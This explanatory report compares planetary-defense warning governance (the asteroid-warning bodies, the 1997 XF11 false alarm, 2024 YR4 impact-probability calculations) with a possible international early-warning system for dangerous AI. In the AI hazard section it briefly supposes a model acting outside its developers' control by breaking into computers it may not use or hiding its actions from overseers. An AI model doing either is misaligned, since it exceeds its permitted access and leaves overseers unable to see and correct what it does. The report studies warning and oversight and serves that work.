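# What planetary defense governance suggests for international early warning on dangerous AI

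## What are the two dangers, and what must a warning system do?

Planetary defense is the effort to find asteroids and comets that could strike Earth, warn of them in time, and prevent an impact or limit its harm. Asteroids and comets are called near-Earth objects (NEOs) if their orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. The United States National Science and Technology Council's *National Preparedness Strategy for Near-Earth Object Hazards and Planetary Defense* (2023) defines this as within 30 million miles (about 48 million kilometres). During the 2010s, states set up an international system to share warnings about these objects, with the United Nations passing the warnings to governments. The system sent its first formal warning in January 2025.

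Advanced artificial intelligence is a newer danger, and governments would benefit from early warning of it too. The asteroid system is an obvious model to consider because rival states take part in it and it deals with something rare and possibly catastrophic. But the two dangers differ a great deal, and which parts of the system are worth copying depends on those differences.

### The asteroid hazard

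Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones. *The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) attributes this to collisions. When a large asteroid breaks up, its fragments together are more likely to hit something and break again than the original was. Over billions of years, these collisions produce a power law, in which the number of asteroids falls steeply as size rises. Earth therefore encounters small objects often and very large ones almost never.

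Four sizes are useful reference points. The counts below are the Council's, except for the share of 140-metre objects found so far, which comes from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). The interval for 20 metres comes from Boslough, and the interval for 50 metres comes from Mehta and Stahl's *When to worry about an asteroid impact* (2022). The intervals for the two largest sizes come from *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný and colleagues, 2024), a statistical model of the whole NEO population.

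| Diameter | What an impact does | Average time between impacts | Estimated number, and share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 m | Explodes in the air, breaking windows and injuring people | About 50 years | Tens of millions below 50 m; under 1% |
| 50 m and up | Can destroy a city | 1,000 years or more | Over 230,000; under 8% |
| 140 m and up | Can devastate a region | About 20,000 years | Up to 25,000; about 45% |
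| 1 km and up | Can have global effects | About 640,000 years | Up to 1,000; about 95% |

The best-documented case at the small end is the asteroid that entered the atmosphere near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk on 15 February 2013, at about 19 kilometres per second. Nobody had detected it beforehand. *Chelyabinsk Airburst, Damage Assessment, Meteorite Recovery, and Characterization* (Popova et al., 2013) estimates its diameter at 19.8 metres, give or take 4.6, and its energy at roughly 500 kilotons of TNT. It shone brightest almost 30 kilometres up and mostly turned to vapour and dust, but its shock wave broke glass in 3,613 of the city's apartment buildings, about 44 percent of them, and brought down the roof of a zinc factory. The paper counts 1,210 injuries in Chelyabinsk itself; *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (Chow and Brown, 2025) gives a total of 1,600. In an internet survey, almost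 half of the complaints were of sore eyes from the fireball and about 5 percent were of cuts. Nobody reported a broken bone. A few hours' notice, with advice to look away and keep clear of windows, would probably have prevented many of these injuries, so a warning can be worth having even when nobody can deflect the object.

A larger object exploded over Tunguska, a thinly populated part of Siberia, in 1908. It flattened trees across more than 2,000 square kilometres, an area Boslough compares to that of a large metropolis. ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026) cites a NASA estimate that the object was about 130 feet (40 metres) in diameter. Scientists have only the fallen forest and sparse instrument records to work from, and their estimates of the explosion's energy range from 3 to 50 megatons. They also disagree about how often such events happen.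 Boslough expects one about every 500 years, while NASA has publicized research that puts them millennia apart. The model of Nesvorný and colleagues implies that an object over 30 metres across hits every 860 to 1,200 years. If the Tunguska object was 40 metres across, impacts of its size must be rarer than that, which favours the estimate of millennia.

No object over 140 metres has hit Earth in modern times, so researchers have to calculate the impact rate. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated the paths of five million near-Earth objects over 150 years, and three hit Earth. That gives each object a chance of about 4 in a billion per year. Multiplying by an estimated 22,800 real objects gives one impact in roughly 11,000 years. This estimate is sensitive to the tiny sample of hits, since two would have given 17,000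 years and four about 8,000, but it is within a factor of two of the 20,000 years in the table. The chance of such an impact somewhere on Earth during a 71-year lifetime is a little more than half a percent, which is higher than the chance that lightning strikes a given person.

A more useful finding for anyone designing a warning system is that such estimates have stayed broadly similar since the 1950s, even though astronomers have found thousands of new objects. The hazard changes little while people study it, and Nugent and colleagues infer that most undiscovered asteroids are "known unknowns", on the same sorts of orbits as those already in the catalogue.

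Impact rates are less certain for objects around 10 metres across. Telescope surveys imply that one hits Earth every 20 to 40 years, while fireball records imply one every 2 to 3 years. Chow and Brown looked for signs that the extra impactors were debris from a larger body that had recently broken apart. They examined 14 impacts since 1994 that US government satellites had recorded, using data the government kept classified until 2022, and found no such signs. The cause of the gap remains unclear. Nesvorný and colleagues, whose model gives an interval of about 40 years, acknowledge that the mismatch with fireball data is a problem.

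At the other end of the scale, an impact by an object a kilometre or more across could harm people everywhere by throwing up enough dust to cool the planet and, in the worst case, stop photosynthesis. Boslough recounts that the first estimate of the overall risk, made in 1994, assumed that a quarter of humanity would die in any impact by an object above a threshold size, somewhere between 0.5 and 3 kilometres. Averaged over time, this came to a few thousand deaths a year, although there are no confirmed deaths from impacts. The estimate has since fallen to about 100 a year because surveys found nearly all the large asteroids and showed that none was on course to hit Earth. Most of the remaining work concerns smaller objects, for which the likely response is evacuation.

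### The AI hazard

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time, so a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next.

A warning about such models would mostly concern a few abilities. A model skilled at cyberattack can find unknown flaws in software and write the code that exploits them, so a small group can do what once took a large team of experts. A model that knows enough biology and laboratory technique could help someone produce a dangerous pathogen they could not have produced alone. Skill at AI research does less direct harm, but a model that does the work of AI researchers speeds up the building of its successors, which leaves everyone else less time to prepare. In cyberattack and biology, the usual fear is that a person misuses the model. A model could also act outside its developers' control without anyone misusing it, for example by breaking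 into computers it has no permission to use or by hiding its actions from the people who oversee it.

Developers and governments use capability evaluations to test whether a model has abilities that could cause large-scale harm. An evaluator might give a model a program with a known flaw and see whether the model can use the flaw to break in. Another might compare how well novices plan a laboratory procedure with and without the model's help. Success is good evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better instructions or extra tools may bring out something the test missed.

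A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or government has said that specified measures apply, such as tighter security around the model or limits on who may use it. A model can cross a threshold without anyone outside the company hearing about it. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unintended action causes or threatens serious harm.

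Based on these definitions, a warning system for AI might carry two different messages: "a model can now do X" and "something has happened". They need separate treatment because an asteroid warning does not closely resemble either.

An asteroid warning concerns a particular object and date. It gives an impact probability, which is the chance of a hit on that date calculated from the observations so far, and a risk corridor, which is the strip of Earth's surface where the object could strike. Astronomers revise the probability as they make more observations, until it is clear whether the object will hit. If the danger falls below the warning threshold, governments receive an all-clear.

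A capability warning describes a standing condition, not an event with a date and an impact corridor. It is more like news that a country has acquired a new weapon than like a forecast. Any harm depends on what people do with the model or what the model does by itself. The warning is also unlikely to end in an all-clear. An asteroid that misses is gone, at least for a while, but an ability shown by one developer's model will probably appear in other developers' models later.

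An incident warning reports harm that has already happened, so that others can stop it from spreading or happening again elsewhere. Chelyabinsk is the nearest asteroid equivalent, since the first notice of the object was the explosion. Fireball records suggest that such reports are worth collecting even where good forecasts exist. Satellite records of past impacts differed from telescope-based estimates by a factor of about ten, and without them nobody would have known that the forecasts for small objects might be wrong. Capability evaluation is a much younger field than orbital mechanics, so it seems reasonable to expect surprises at least as large, and people who received only capability warnings would be slow to learn of them.

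Frontier models also change faster than the asteroid population. Astronomers can estimate the rate of large impacts from objects whose orbits have changed little for as long as astronomers have studied them. Next year's AI warnings may concern models that do not exist yet, and a lack of serious incidents so far is weak evidence that those models will be safe.

### Four functions, and who performs them for asteroids

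Any warning system has to detect a danger, grade it, notify the people who need to know, and decide on a response. The National Science and Technology Council similarly divides planetary defense into finding and tracking objects, characterizing them, warning and advising, and planning and carrying out a response.

Detecting means noticing that there may be a danger. Every other step depends on it, and it fails more often than you would expect from the figures for large asteroids. The NASA Office of Inspector General describes 2019 OK, an asteroid between 60 and 130 metres across. Astronomers discovered it on the day it flew past, well inside the Moon's orbit. They found another, 2020 LD, only after it had passed. For AI, detection would come from capability evaluations and whoever first notices an incident.

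Grading means judging how serious a danger is on a scale that everyone involved interprets the same way. With such a scale, they can avoid issuing warnings about trivial cases and agree on a notification threshold, the level at which a warning must go out. Without a threshold, someone has to decide each time whether to raise the alarm, and may have reasons to delay.

Notifying means getting the graded warning to those who can act, through a channel set up before the emergency. Deciding on a response means choosing what to do and who will do it. For an asteroid, the choices are to deflect it, evacuate, or wait for better data. For AI, they might include repairing vulnerable software, restricting a model, or halting its training. A system can perform one function well and another badly. For example, it might calculate an asteroid's orbit precisely but fail to get the result to a government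 that needs it.

Four bodies share this work for asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, is a voluntary network of observers and orbit calculators that finds and tracks hazardous objects and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which the European Space Agency chairs, advises on deflection missions and has 20 member agencies, according to Kofler in *Near Earth Asteroids*. The Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS) is the UN committee where states discuss space matters, including asteroid hazards. The United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), where Kofler works, serves that committee and passes IAWN's warnings to member states.

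### How to tell whether a feature transfers

We test each feature of this system by identifying the condition that makes it work for asteroids and checking whether that condition also holds for AI, rather than recommending the features that sound sensible.

Independent checking requires evidence that is open to people who have no control over the dangerous thing. Asteroids meet this condition because anyone with a good enough telescope can observe them. When astronomers found the asteroid 2024 YR4, the subject of the January 2025 warning, observers around the world sent their measurements to a common clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. Kofler describes how three separate centres then calculated the chance of impact: one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency, and a third known as the NEO Dynamic Site. Governments could trust the number because several parties had reached it separately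 from the same observations.

Many frontier models run on computers that their developers control, so outsiders can test them only with the access the developers allow. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and outsiders can check those fairly independently. The independent checking used for asteroids therefore transfers to only some frontier models. For the rest, the question is whether states could secure access for outside testers, perhaps through a law, which was never necessary for asteroids.

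The test depends on knowing that a feature works for asteroids, but the record is short. The system has sent one formal warning, about an object that further observation showed would miss Earth. That warning tested detection, grading and notification in practice, but nobody has yet had to decide whether to deflect an asteroid that was going to hit.

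## How did rival states come to share an asteroid warning system?

Rival states joined a system that astronomers had mostly built already. Its oldest part is the Minor Planet Center, which collected the measurements of 2024 YR4. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the world association of professional astronomers, set up the center in 1947. Professional and amateur observers in many countries sent it their measurements for decades, as van der Hucht (2019) recounts in *The IAU and hazardous Near Earth Objects*. Until about 2000, it ran on informal agreements without a written contract. Its job was to track asteroids and comets in general, most of which never come near Earth.

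### The Spaceguard surveys and the 1998 alarm

The United States was the first government to pay for a serious search. In 1992 a NASA committee proposed the Spaceguard Survey, an international telescope search aimed mainly at asteroids over a kilometre across. But NASA spent only about $1.5 million a year on searches before 1998, according to Chapman's *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999). In 1998 Congress asked NASA to find 90 percent of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. In 2005 it added a goal of finding 90 percent of those over 140 metres by 2020, according to JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018). NASA eventually exceeded the first goal but missed the second by a wide margin.

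The surveys were finding asteroids faster than astronomers were set up to assess them. In December 1997 a telescope in Arizona picked up 1997 XF11, an asteroid one or two kilometres across. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the Minor Planet Center, told astronomers that it would pass about 46,000 kilometres from Earth in October 2028. In a note for the press, he added that a collision was unlikely but possible. Other astronomers calculated from his figures that the chance was at least 1 in 1,000, and the story made headlines around the world.

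Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), asked Marsden for the measurements. They waited about two hours for the newest ones, and Chodas confirmed within 15 minutes of receiving them that the asteroid would not hit in 2028. The short distance in the announcement was misleading. Early measurements of an asteroid can only narrow its future position to a range of places, and for XF11 that range was a strip more than a thousand times longer than it was wide. The middle of the strip was near Earth, but no part of it touched Earth. Marsden declined to circulate the correction that evening. The next day an astronomer found XF11 on photographs from 1990, and the longer record showed that it would pass at about two and a half times the Moon's distance.

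Chapman blames the way the work was organized as well as the individual mistake. Marsden usually held back new measurements for a month, so nobody could check his result before he announced it. The older measurements, which were public, would also have ruled out an impact, but nobody had the job of doing the calculation. Chapman was himself involved in the dispute, having telephoned Marsden to plead with him to compare notes with Yeomans. Marsden defended his alert, arguing that it had prompted the search that turned up the 1990 photographs. He also showed that, without those photographs, there was about 1 chance in 100,000 that the 2028 pass would put the asteroid on course to hit in 2037 or 2040. Chodas agreed with that figure, but it does not justify the warning about 2028. Karri Muinonen in Helsinki, using a different method, found that measurements taken by 22 December 1997 already made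 a 2028 impact practically impossible.

NASA opened an office at JPL that summer to calculate the orbits of near-Earth objects, and Marsden began to release measurements sooner. NASA also suggested that astronomers tell its officials of a predicted impact about 24 hours before telling the public. Chapman thought some notice was reasonable but disliked the idea of an international clearing house reporting to one country's space agency. The IAU was in a weak position to object because it had withdrawn its own modest funding from the Center, and only NASA had stepped in to fund it.

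### From confidential review to open checking

The IAU responded by having experts check predictions before anyone published them. Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa tried this informally in 1999, when he and his colleagues found a 1-in-a-billion chance that the asteroid 1999 AN10 would hit Earth. He sent the work to other specialists, gave them two weeks to object, and then put it on his website without publicity. The moderator of an internet newsletter found it and alleged a cover-up.

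The IAU went ahead with a formal procedure anyway. The version the IAU (2001) published covered any prediction at least as serious as the background risk from asteroids in general. Astronomers could send their data and calculations to a small team, which would review them in confidence, normally within 72 hours. Taking part was voluntary, and astronomers could publish their predictions regardless of what the reviewers concluded. SpaceNews reported an early case in which reviewers took 72 hours to confirm a 1 in 500 chance that a very small object, 2000 SG344, would hit Earth in 2030.

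This arrangement soon gave way to a simpler one. *The IAU Role* (Engvold 2007) records a discussion in which the astronomer Alan Harris said the review committee had "backfired" because it worked essentially in secret. Giovanni Valsecchi, who had served on it, replied that checking a doubtful result is not secrecy, and that the committee had existed because at first only one group in the world was doing the calculations. From 2002 there were two, at JPL and in Pisa. Both used public measurements, and Pisa also published its software so that outsiders could reproduce its results. When the two groups agreed on a serious prediction, they posted it within minutes.

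The asteroid Apophis was a hard test of this method. When the two groups first calculated a possible impact in December 2004, the measurements were so poor that they spent three days checking before publishing. On 26 December the probability of impact reached 1 in 37. The Indian Ocean tsunami struck the same day, and the press barely mentioned the asteroid. Later observations ruled out the impact. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) of a steering committee meeting sets out plans to observe Apophis in three phases before it passes close to Earth in April 2029.

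By the mid-2000s, astronomers could calculate an impact probability that other astronomers believed, but they had no established way to report it to a government. In January 2004 they resolved another false alarm in less than half a day, but an account published by SpaceRef attributed this to "ad hoc, unofficial, and often unfunded" cooperation. In the discussion Engvold records, Valsecchi said that discovery and impact monitoring were only the first link in a chain, and that the other links, such as civil protection and law, did not yet exist.

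### How the United Nations came in

COPUOS had been interested in asteroids since 1999. That July, a UN space conference in Vienna drew up terms of reference for Action Team 14, which would look for gaps in the world's asteroid work and propose better coordination. Van der Hucht, who represented the IAU on the team, gives much of the credit for what followed to the Association of Space Explorers, a professional society of astronauts and cosmonauts. The association took up the problem in 2005, after the Indian Ocean tsunami and Hurricane Katrina. According to SatNews' *In Order To Protect And Serve Against Asteroid Anxieties* (2008), the association, which by then had members from 33 countries, set up an international panel and held four workshops on the scientific, legal, political and disaster-management questions. The panel's report, *Asteroid Threats: A Call for Global Response*, came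 out in September 2008.

The astronauts proposed three groups, one of which would plan deflection missions. That group had its own workshop in October 2010 at a European Space Agency (ESA) centre in Darmstadt, Germany. Secure World Foundation's *NEO Mission Planning and Operations Group Workshop* lists participants from ESA, NASA, and the German, French and British space agencies, but mentions no Russian or Chinese agency. One talk covered the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee, in which space agencies were already working together on debris in orbit. The workshop's recommendations went to COPUOS through Action Team 14.

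Action Team 14 recommended two groups, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). The UN endorsed SMPAG's formation in 2013 (Drolshagen, Kofler and Koschny, 2021, *Scope, objectives and first results of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*). That October, SatNews reported that the General Assembly had adopted the proposals (*Association of Space Explorers (ASE)—Global Cooperation Needed To Counter Asteroids (Event)*, 2013). Both groups date from 2014. The Assembly addressed asteroids again in its space resolutions of December 2014 (69/85) and December 2015 (70/82). The 2014 resolution stresses sharing information so that every country knows of a threat, especially developing countries that can do little to predict one themselves.

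The push for an international early warning system began before the Chelyabinsk explosion of February 2013. The astronauts' report was more than four years old by then, and the IAU had formally called for such a system in August 2012. The explosion drew attention to the subject and may have sped up the endorsement.

### What the members have agreed to

The UN recommended IAWN, but the network operates independently. Each member separately signs a short text, IAWN's *Statement of Intent for Participation in the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2025). Members pay for their own work and accept the existing division of labour among the main centres. They agree to free and open exchange of all data submitted to the network, apart from a short delay for processing. They also agree to consult the recognized centres before making any public statement about a possible impact, a rule that Marsden's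 1998 announcement would have broken. The text ends with a declaration that signing it is not a binding commitment.

Most of the signatories are not states. In February 2025 there were 61, from 28 countries (Fast 2025, *International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) Update*). A later list, IAWN's *Membership*, has 88, ranging from NASA to individual amateurs who measure asteroid positions from their own observatories. The steering committee must approve new members. In February 2026 it adopted stricter guidelines, under which applicants must generally show that they have made a substantial contribution.

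SMPAG is closer to ordinary diplomacy because its members are space agencies and other government bodies. Drolshagen and colleagues describe it as a technical group with a political "touch". It works by consensus, its members cover their own costs, and it can present options for a deflection mission but cannot decide on one. When the use of nuclear devices came up, members found the subject so sensitive that they agreed only to collect what others had already published.

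### Who pays, and what cuts would do

Much of the international network is American. NASA-funded surveys have made over 90 percent of discoveries, by JPL's count. The Minor Planet Center depends on a NASA grant, and NASA also supplies IAWN's coordinating officer and website. The steering committee's terms of reference (IAWN, 2024) guarantee NASA and the European Space Agency a seat each. The membership page lists ten members, five from NASA or programmes it funds and five from European institutions. The seat for contact with emergency managers is vacant.

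A deep cut to NASA's asteroid budget would therefore do damage that the other members could not quickly repair. With fewer surveys, astronomers would discover fewer asteroids. Losing the Minor Planet Center would do harm sooner, because every group that calculates impact probabilities relies on it for measurements. The European centres could go on calculating, but with less data. No member has a duty to make up the shortfall, and the last time the Center lost a funder, only NASA replaced the money. Even small sums are hard to find. At the February 2026 meeting, the UN's outer space office was looking for someone to provide half-time secretariat support for the international year of asteroid awareness in 2029.

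### Russia and China

Russia and China both take part. IAWN's membership page lists China's national space agency and a Chinese observatory. From Russia it lists the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics and several other institutes and observatories, but not the space agency, Roscosmos. One of the observatories is in Crimea, and IAWN lists it under the Russian Academy of Sciences, a description that Ukraine would reject. A treaty between states might well have stalled over that description, but IAWN needed only the observatory's signature. The Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian space agencies were all members of SMPAG in April 2021.

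No one on IAWN's steering committee comes from a Russian or Chinese institution, and the four official contact points the committee has named for orbit analysis are all American or European. China and Russia can see and contribute data, but they have little say in how the network runs.

China may soon depend less on the shared warning system. On 30 June 2026, its space agency announced plans for a network of large ground telescopes and a constellation of space telescopes. The space telescopes would watch for asteroids coming from the direction of the Sun, which ground telescopes cannot see. The network is part of a planetary defense system that is still under feasibility study, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The News International's *China reveals plans for an asteroid early-warning network* (2026) noted that officials had given few concrete details. China is also developing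 software to calculate orbits and impact probabilities automatically.

Whether this strengthens the shared system depends on what China does with the results. In *How to Defend Against Asteroid Impacts* (Fu, 2026), the project's chief scientist, Li Mingtao, said that a credible and urgent threat would be reported first to the competent authority in China, then to the public once the facts were confirmed. Li described no step for telling IAWN. However, *China to Build a Space-Ground Monitoring System for Near-Earth Asteroids* (Gu and Liu, 2026) reports that the agency's chief engineer promised to work with international counterparts. China's commitment to IAWN covers only data submitted to the network, so China could withhold its own observations without breaking that commitment. If it shares them, other countries will gain a view of a part of the sky they see poorly, and perhaps another independent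 check on impact probabilities. NASA also asked for much the same practice of telling one's own government first in 1998.

### Why rivals cooperated

Rival states could share a warning system in large part because astronomers had already been pooling their measurements for decades. States did not have to negotiate who would give data to whom, and a country that stayed out would have lost influence without hiding anything. IAWN's charter says the network would link institutions "already performing" the necessary work. But pooling data was not enough to prevent a false alarm in 1998, because one person controlled access to the newest measurements.

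Existing ties between scientists certainly helped, even though some were strained. Marsden and Yeomans, for example, had been on cool terms since an earlier dispute over a comet. Separate groups in California, Pisa and Helsinki settled arguments by running the same measurements through different software and comparing the results.

Asteroids also belong to no state, so a government can pass on a warning without accusing anyone or losing face. This matters because the same states, working by consensus in the same committee, COPUOS, find it much harder to agree when the subject is their own conduct or relative standing. The Secure World Foundation reported that in 2026 the committee's members could not agree on the full work plan of a group on the long-term sustainability of space activities, or on how the committee's documents should refer to developing countries.

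Joining was also cheap, partly because the United States was paying for most of the searching. That gave others a good reason to join, but it also left the system vulnerable to a change in American priorities. It also mattered who paid. Chapman expected "consternation" among foreign scientists if the US Air Force, which already operated the most productive survey, took over the whole search.

The lack of binding duties is the hardest explanation to judge. It must have made signing easier, and it let SMPAG set aside a subject like nuclear devices without losing members. But no state has ever been asked to do anything expensive or embarrassing under the system, so nobody knows how members would behave if they were. Any ranking of the explanations is partly guesswork, because all these conditions were present together and there is only one such system. The shared data and the absence of an owner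 seem the most important, since there would have been nothing to join without the data, and an owner would have given some states a reason to stay away.

### What the order of events suggests

The system was built in parts over almost seventy years. A shared store of measurements came in 1947, a public scale of danger in 1999, and routine checking by two independent groups in 2002. The UN endorsed the system in 2013, after diplomats had seen these parts working. SMPAG and IAWN then worked out the numerical thresholds for sending a warning as one of their first joint tasks.

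This suggests that a new warning system would at first benefit more from a shared store of evidence, and a second team to check the first team's findings, than from a seat at the UN. An agreed route through the UN is of little use until there are warnings that governments would believe.

The same order would be harder to follow for AI. Observers gave their measurements away because the Minor Planet Center turned them into orbits and decided whose name went on a new comet. AI developers, however, have commercial reasons to keep test results private. The practical starting point is probably evidence that can be collected without anyone's permission, such as outsiders' tests of models that anyone can download and incident reports from the people affected.

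Asteroid astronomers also had time to learn from their mistakes. Fifteen years passed between the XF11 alarm and the UN's endorsement, no large asteroid hit in the meantime, and the false alarm did little harm beyond a day of frightening headlines. A mistaken AI warning would probably name a company, and perhaps a country, and could discourage both from taking part. Exercises with invented warnings would be a less harmful way to find weak points in the system. IAWN and SMPAG still use such exercises, and IAWN's steering committee wants the next one to involve emergency services more fully.

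## How is an asteroid's danger measured, and which numbers trigger action?

An asteroid warning depends on the estimated chance that the object will hit and on its estimated size. Astronomers calculate the chance of impact from the object's changing position in the sky, which they can measure very precisely. They usually have to infer its size from its brightness, which is a much less reliable guide.

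### From a moving dot to an orbit

Survey telescopes photograph large areas of sky, and their software looks for dots that move against the stars. ATLAS, a survey that the University of Hawaii runs with NASA funding, discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 in this routine way. Its telescope in Chile first photographed the asteroid at 05:43 UTC on 27 December 2024 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). About three hours later, ATLAS sent four position measurements to the Minor Planet Center, which listed the object on a public page of candidates that need confirming. Observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia soon found it again. The observer in Japan was an independent astronomer with a 26-centimetre telescope.

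The Center announced the asteroid's name 12 hours after the first photograph. Its software did the work automatically, as it now does for about half of new objects. By the time 2024 YR4 faded from view, 63 observing stations had contributed 504 measurements, which anyone can download for free.

To turn measurements into an orbit, a program starts with a guess. It calculates where an asteroid on that orbit would have appeared at the time of each observation, and compares this with where the asteroid did appear. It then adjusts the orbit to minimize the total mismatch,

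Q = Σ (eᵢ / σᵢ)²

where eᵢ is the mismatch for one measurement and σᵢ is the expected error of that measurement. Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, use a general form of this sum that also allows for errors that are related to one another. Dividing by σ makes precise measurements count for more.

Choosing σ takes some judgement. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, describes observers who sent measurements without error estimates. Analysts gave those measurements less weight, though some were good. They excluded others because the observers had used outdated star catalogues.

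The best-fitting orbit is the most likely of many that fit the measurements almost equally well. For 2024 YR4, the earliest measurements narrowed the range of possible orbits most, because the asteroid was closest to Earth then. Astronomers remeasured several of the early images, and the ATLAS team also found a faint streak in a photograph from 25 December, two days before the discovery.

### Sampling the possible orbits

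The simplest way to get an impact probability is to draw a large random sample of the orbits that fit, calculate where each one leads, and count the hits. Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta*, did this to find the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032. About 10,000 sample orbits produced 410 hits, a chance of 4.1 percent, give or take 0.2. The margin follows from the formula √(P(1−P)/n), where P is the probability and n is the number of samples. (Later observations ruled out the lunar impact.)

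Random sampling is too slow for finding very small chances of impact. *NEOForCE* (Vavilov and Hestroffer, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that even a rough estimate of an impact probability P needs about 10/P samples. A chance of 1 in 10 million would therefore take about 100 million simulated orbits for each asteroid, and there are about 40,000 known near-Earth asteroids to check.

As a shortcut, NASA's Sentry-II program draws 10,000 "virtual asteroids", follows each one for 100 years, and notes every approach within 0.1 astronomical units (about 15 million kilometres) of Earth. For each group of similar approaches, it adds an imaginary measurement that places the asteroid at Earth on that date, and fits the orbit again. If an orbit fits both the imaginary measurement and the real ones, the program usually finds it. The impact probability is the share of the whole range of possible orbits that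 lies in the surrounding region of orbits that hit Earth. Roa and colleagues estimate that this method finds 99 percent of possible impacts with a probability of 3 in 10 million.

The systems at ESA and NEODyS use a different shortcut, spacing their virtual asteroids along a single line. Most of the uncertainty usually lies along that line, as it did for 1997 XF11, because astronomers know an asteroid's path better than they know how far along it the asteroid has travelled.

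### What the separate calculations can catch

Soon after 2024 YR4 was discovered, the three centres each calculated about a 0.05 percent chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. Their figures were within 20 percent of one another. The case was serious enough for the centres to alert each other and check the result before posting it.

Their figures later moved further apart. In late January, NASA's centre put the chance of impact at 0.5 percent, NEODyS at 0.89 and ESA at 0.99. At the peak on 18 February, NASA put it at 3.1 percent, ESA at 2.8 and NEODyS at 2.3. A government official could reasonably treat all three peak figures as "about 3 percent", but the January figures show that two competent teams can differ by a factor of two.

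*Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025), co-written by analysts from all three centres, describes how the centres exchanged orbits and discussed which measurements to trust. This probably improved the results, but it also made them less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. Borzych reports that the centres agreed to verify one another's data while keeping their own methods. That arrangement can catch a programming mistake or a bad decision by one team, but it could miss an error in measurements that all three use.

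Overlapping observations partly protect against such errors. In February 2025, IAWN coordinated the large telescopes so that no result would depend on a single station. Astronomers concluded that two or three observatories per observing period were ideal, since one alone could bias the calculated orbit and more than three wasted telescope time.

Other groups provide further checks. Japan's space agency ran its own software on 2024 YR4 and got slightly lower figures. Vavilov and Hestroffer have built a monitoring system that starts from orbits calculated at the Paris Observatory. In a test on five asteroids, it found nearly all the possible impacts that Sentry-II had reported with chances above 1 in 10 million. It also found several that Sentry-II had missed, with chances between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. Those are far too unlikely to justify a warning, but they show that a second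 method can find gaps even in a mature system.

### Why the probability rises before it collapses

The estimated impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 rose for weeks and then fell to nearly zero. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this pattern is common. Suppose an asteroid will cross a line that runs through Earth, at a point 280,000 kilometres from Earth's centre. Astronomers know only that it will cross somewhere within a certain stretch of that line, with every point equally likely. Earth covers about 13,000 kilometres of the line.

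| Observations so far | Strip of possible crossing points (Earth is at 0) | Length of strip | Chance of impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few days | −500,000 to 1,100,000 km | 1,600,000 km | 0.8% |
| Two weeks | −100,000 to 700,000 km | 800,000 km | 1.6% |
| Six weeks | −20,000 to 380,000 km | 400,000 km | 3.3% |
| Eight weeks | 150,000 to 350,000 km | 200,000 km | 0% |

The asteroid's path is the same in every row. As the strip shrinks, Earth takes up a larger share of it, so the chance of impact doubles each time the strip halves. Eventually the strip no longer includes Earth, and the chance falls to zero.

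A rise in the probability, as in the first three rows, means that the chance of impact is higher than it was, but it is no reason to expect another rise. A sound probability already allows for what later observations might show. At 1.6 percent, the next halving of the strip could double the figure or reduce it to zero, and these possibilities balance out. One commenter on the updates that ESA (2025) posted about 2024 YR4 overlooked this and reasoned that the probability would pass 50 percent if it kept growing at the same rate.

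Unlike in the example, a real asteroid is more likely to cross near the middle of the strip than near the edge. The probability of impact therefore falls in steps as Earth moves towards the edge. ESA's figure for 2024 YR4 fell from 2.8 percent to 1.4 and then 0.16 within a couple of days. The James Webb Space Telescope measured the asteroid's position again in February 2026. According to *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), this reduced the uncertainty in its 2032 crossing point from 23,000 kilometres to 720. The asteroid will pass about 280,000 kilometres to one side of Earth and has no chance of hitting Earth in the next 100 years.

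Old photographs can sometimes show sooner whether an asteroid will hit Earth. If 2024 YR4 had been on course to hit, it would have been in a particular patch of sky on 2 September 2016. A telescope in Arizona photographed that patch, and several people searched the images without finding the asteroid, but it would have been barely bright enough to show up. The three centres and the Minor Planet Center have a written protocol for when failing to find an asteroid counts as evidence. These images did not meet its criteria, so the centres did not change the impact probability. Having the rule beforehand made it easier to resist a reassuring conclusion that the evidence did not support.

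### Size from brightness

A telescope that sees an asteroid as a point of light cannot measure its width. Astronomers instead calculate its absolute magnitude, H, which is how bright it would look if it were fully lit and one astronomical unit (the distance from Earth to the Sun) from both the Sun and the observer. The scale runs backwards, so fainter objects have higher numbers. The diameter is then

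D = (1329 km / √albedo) × 10^(−H/5)

where albedo is the fraction of sunlight that the surface reflects.

For an asteroid with H = 24, the last term is about 0.0000158, which multiplied by 1329 kilometres gives 21 metres. The albedo is usually unknown, so ESA's *Definitions & Assumptions* gives a default range from 0.05 (very dark) to 0.25. Dividing 21 metres by the square roots of these numbers gives 94 metres and 42 metres. IAWN gave essentially the same range, 40 to 90 metres, in its warning for 2024 YR4.

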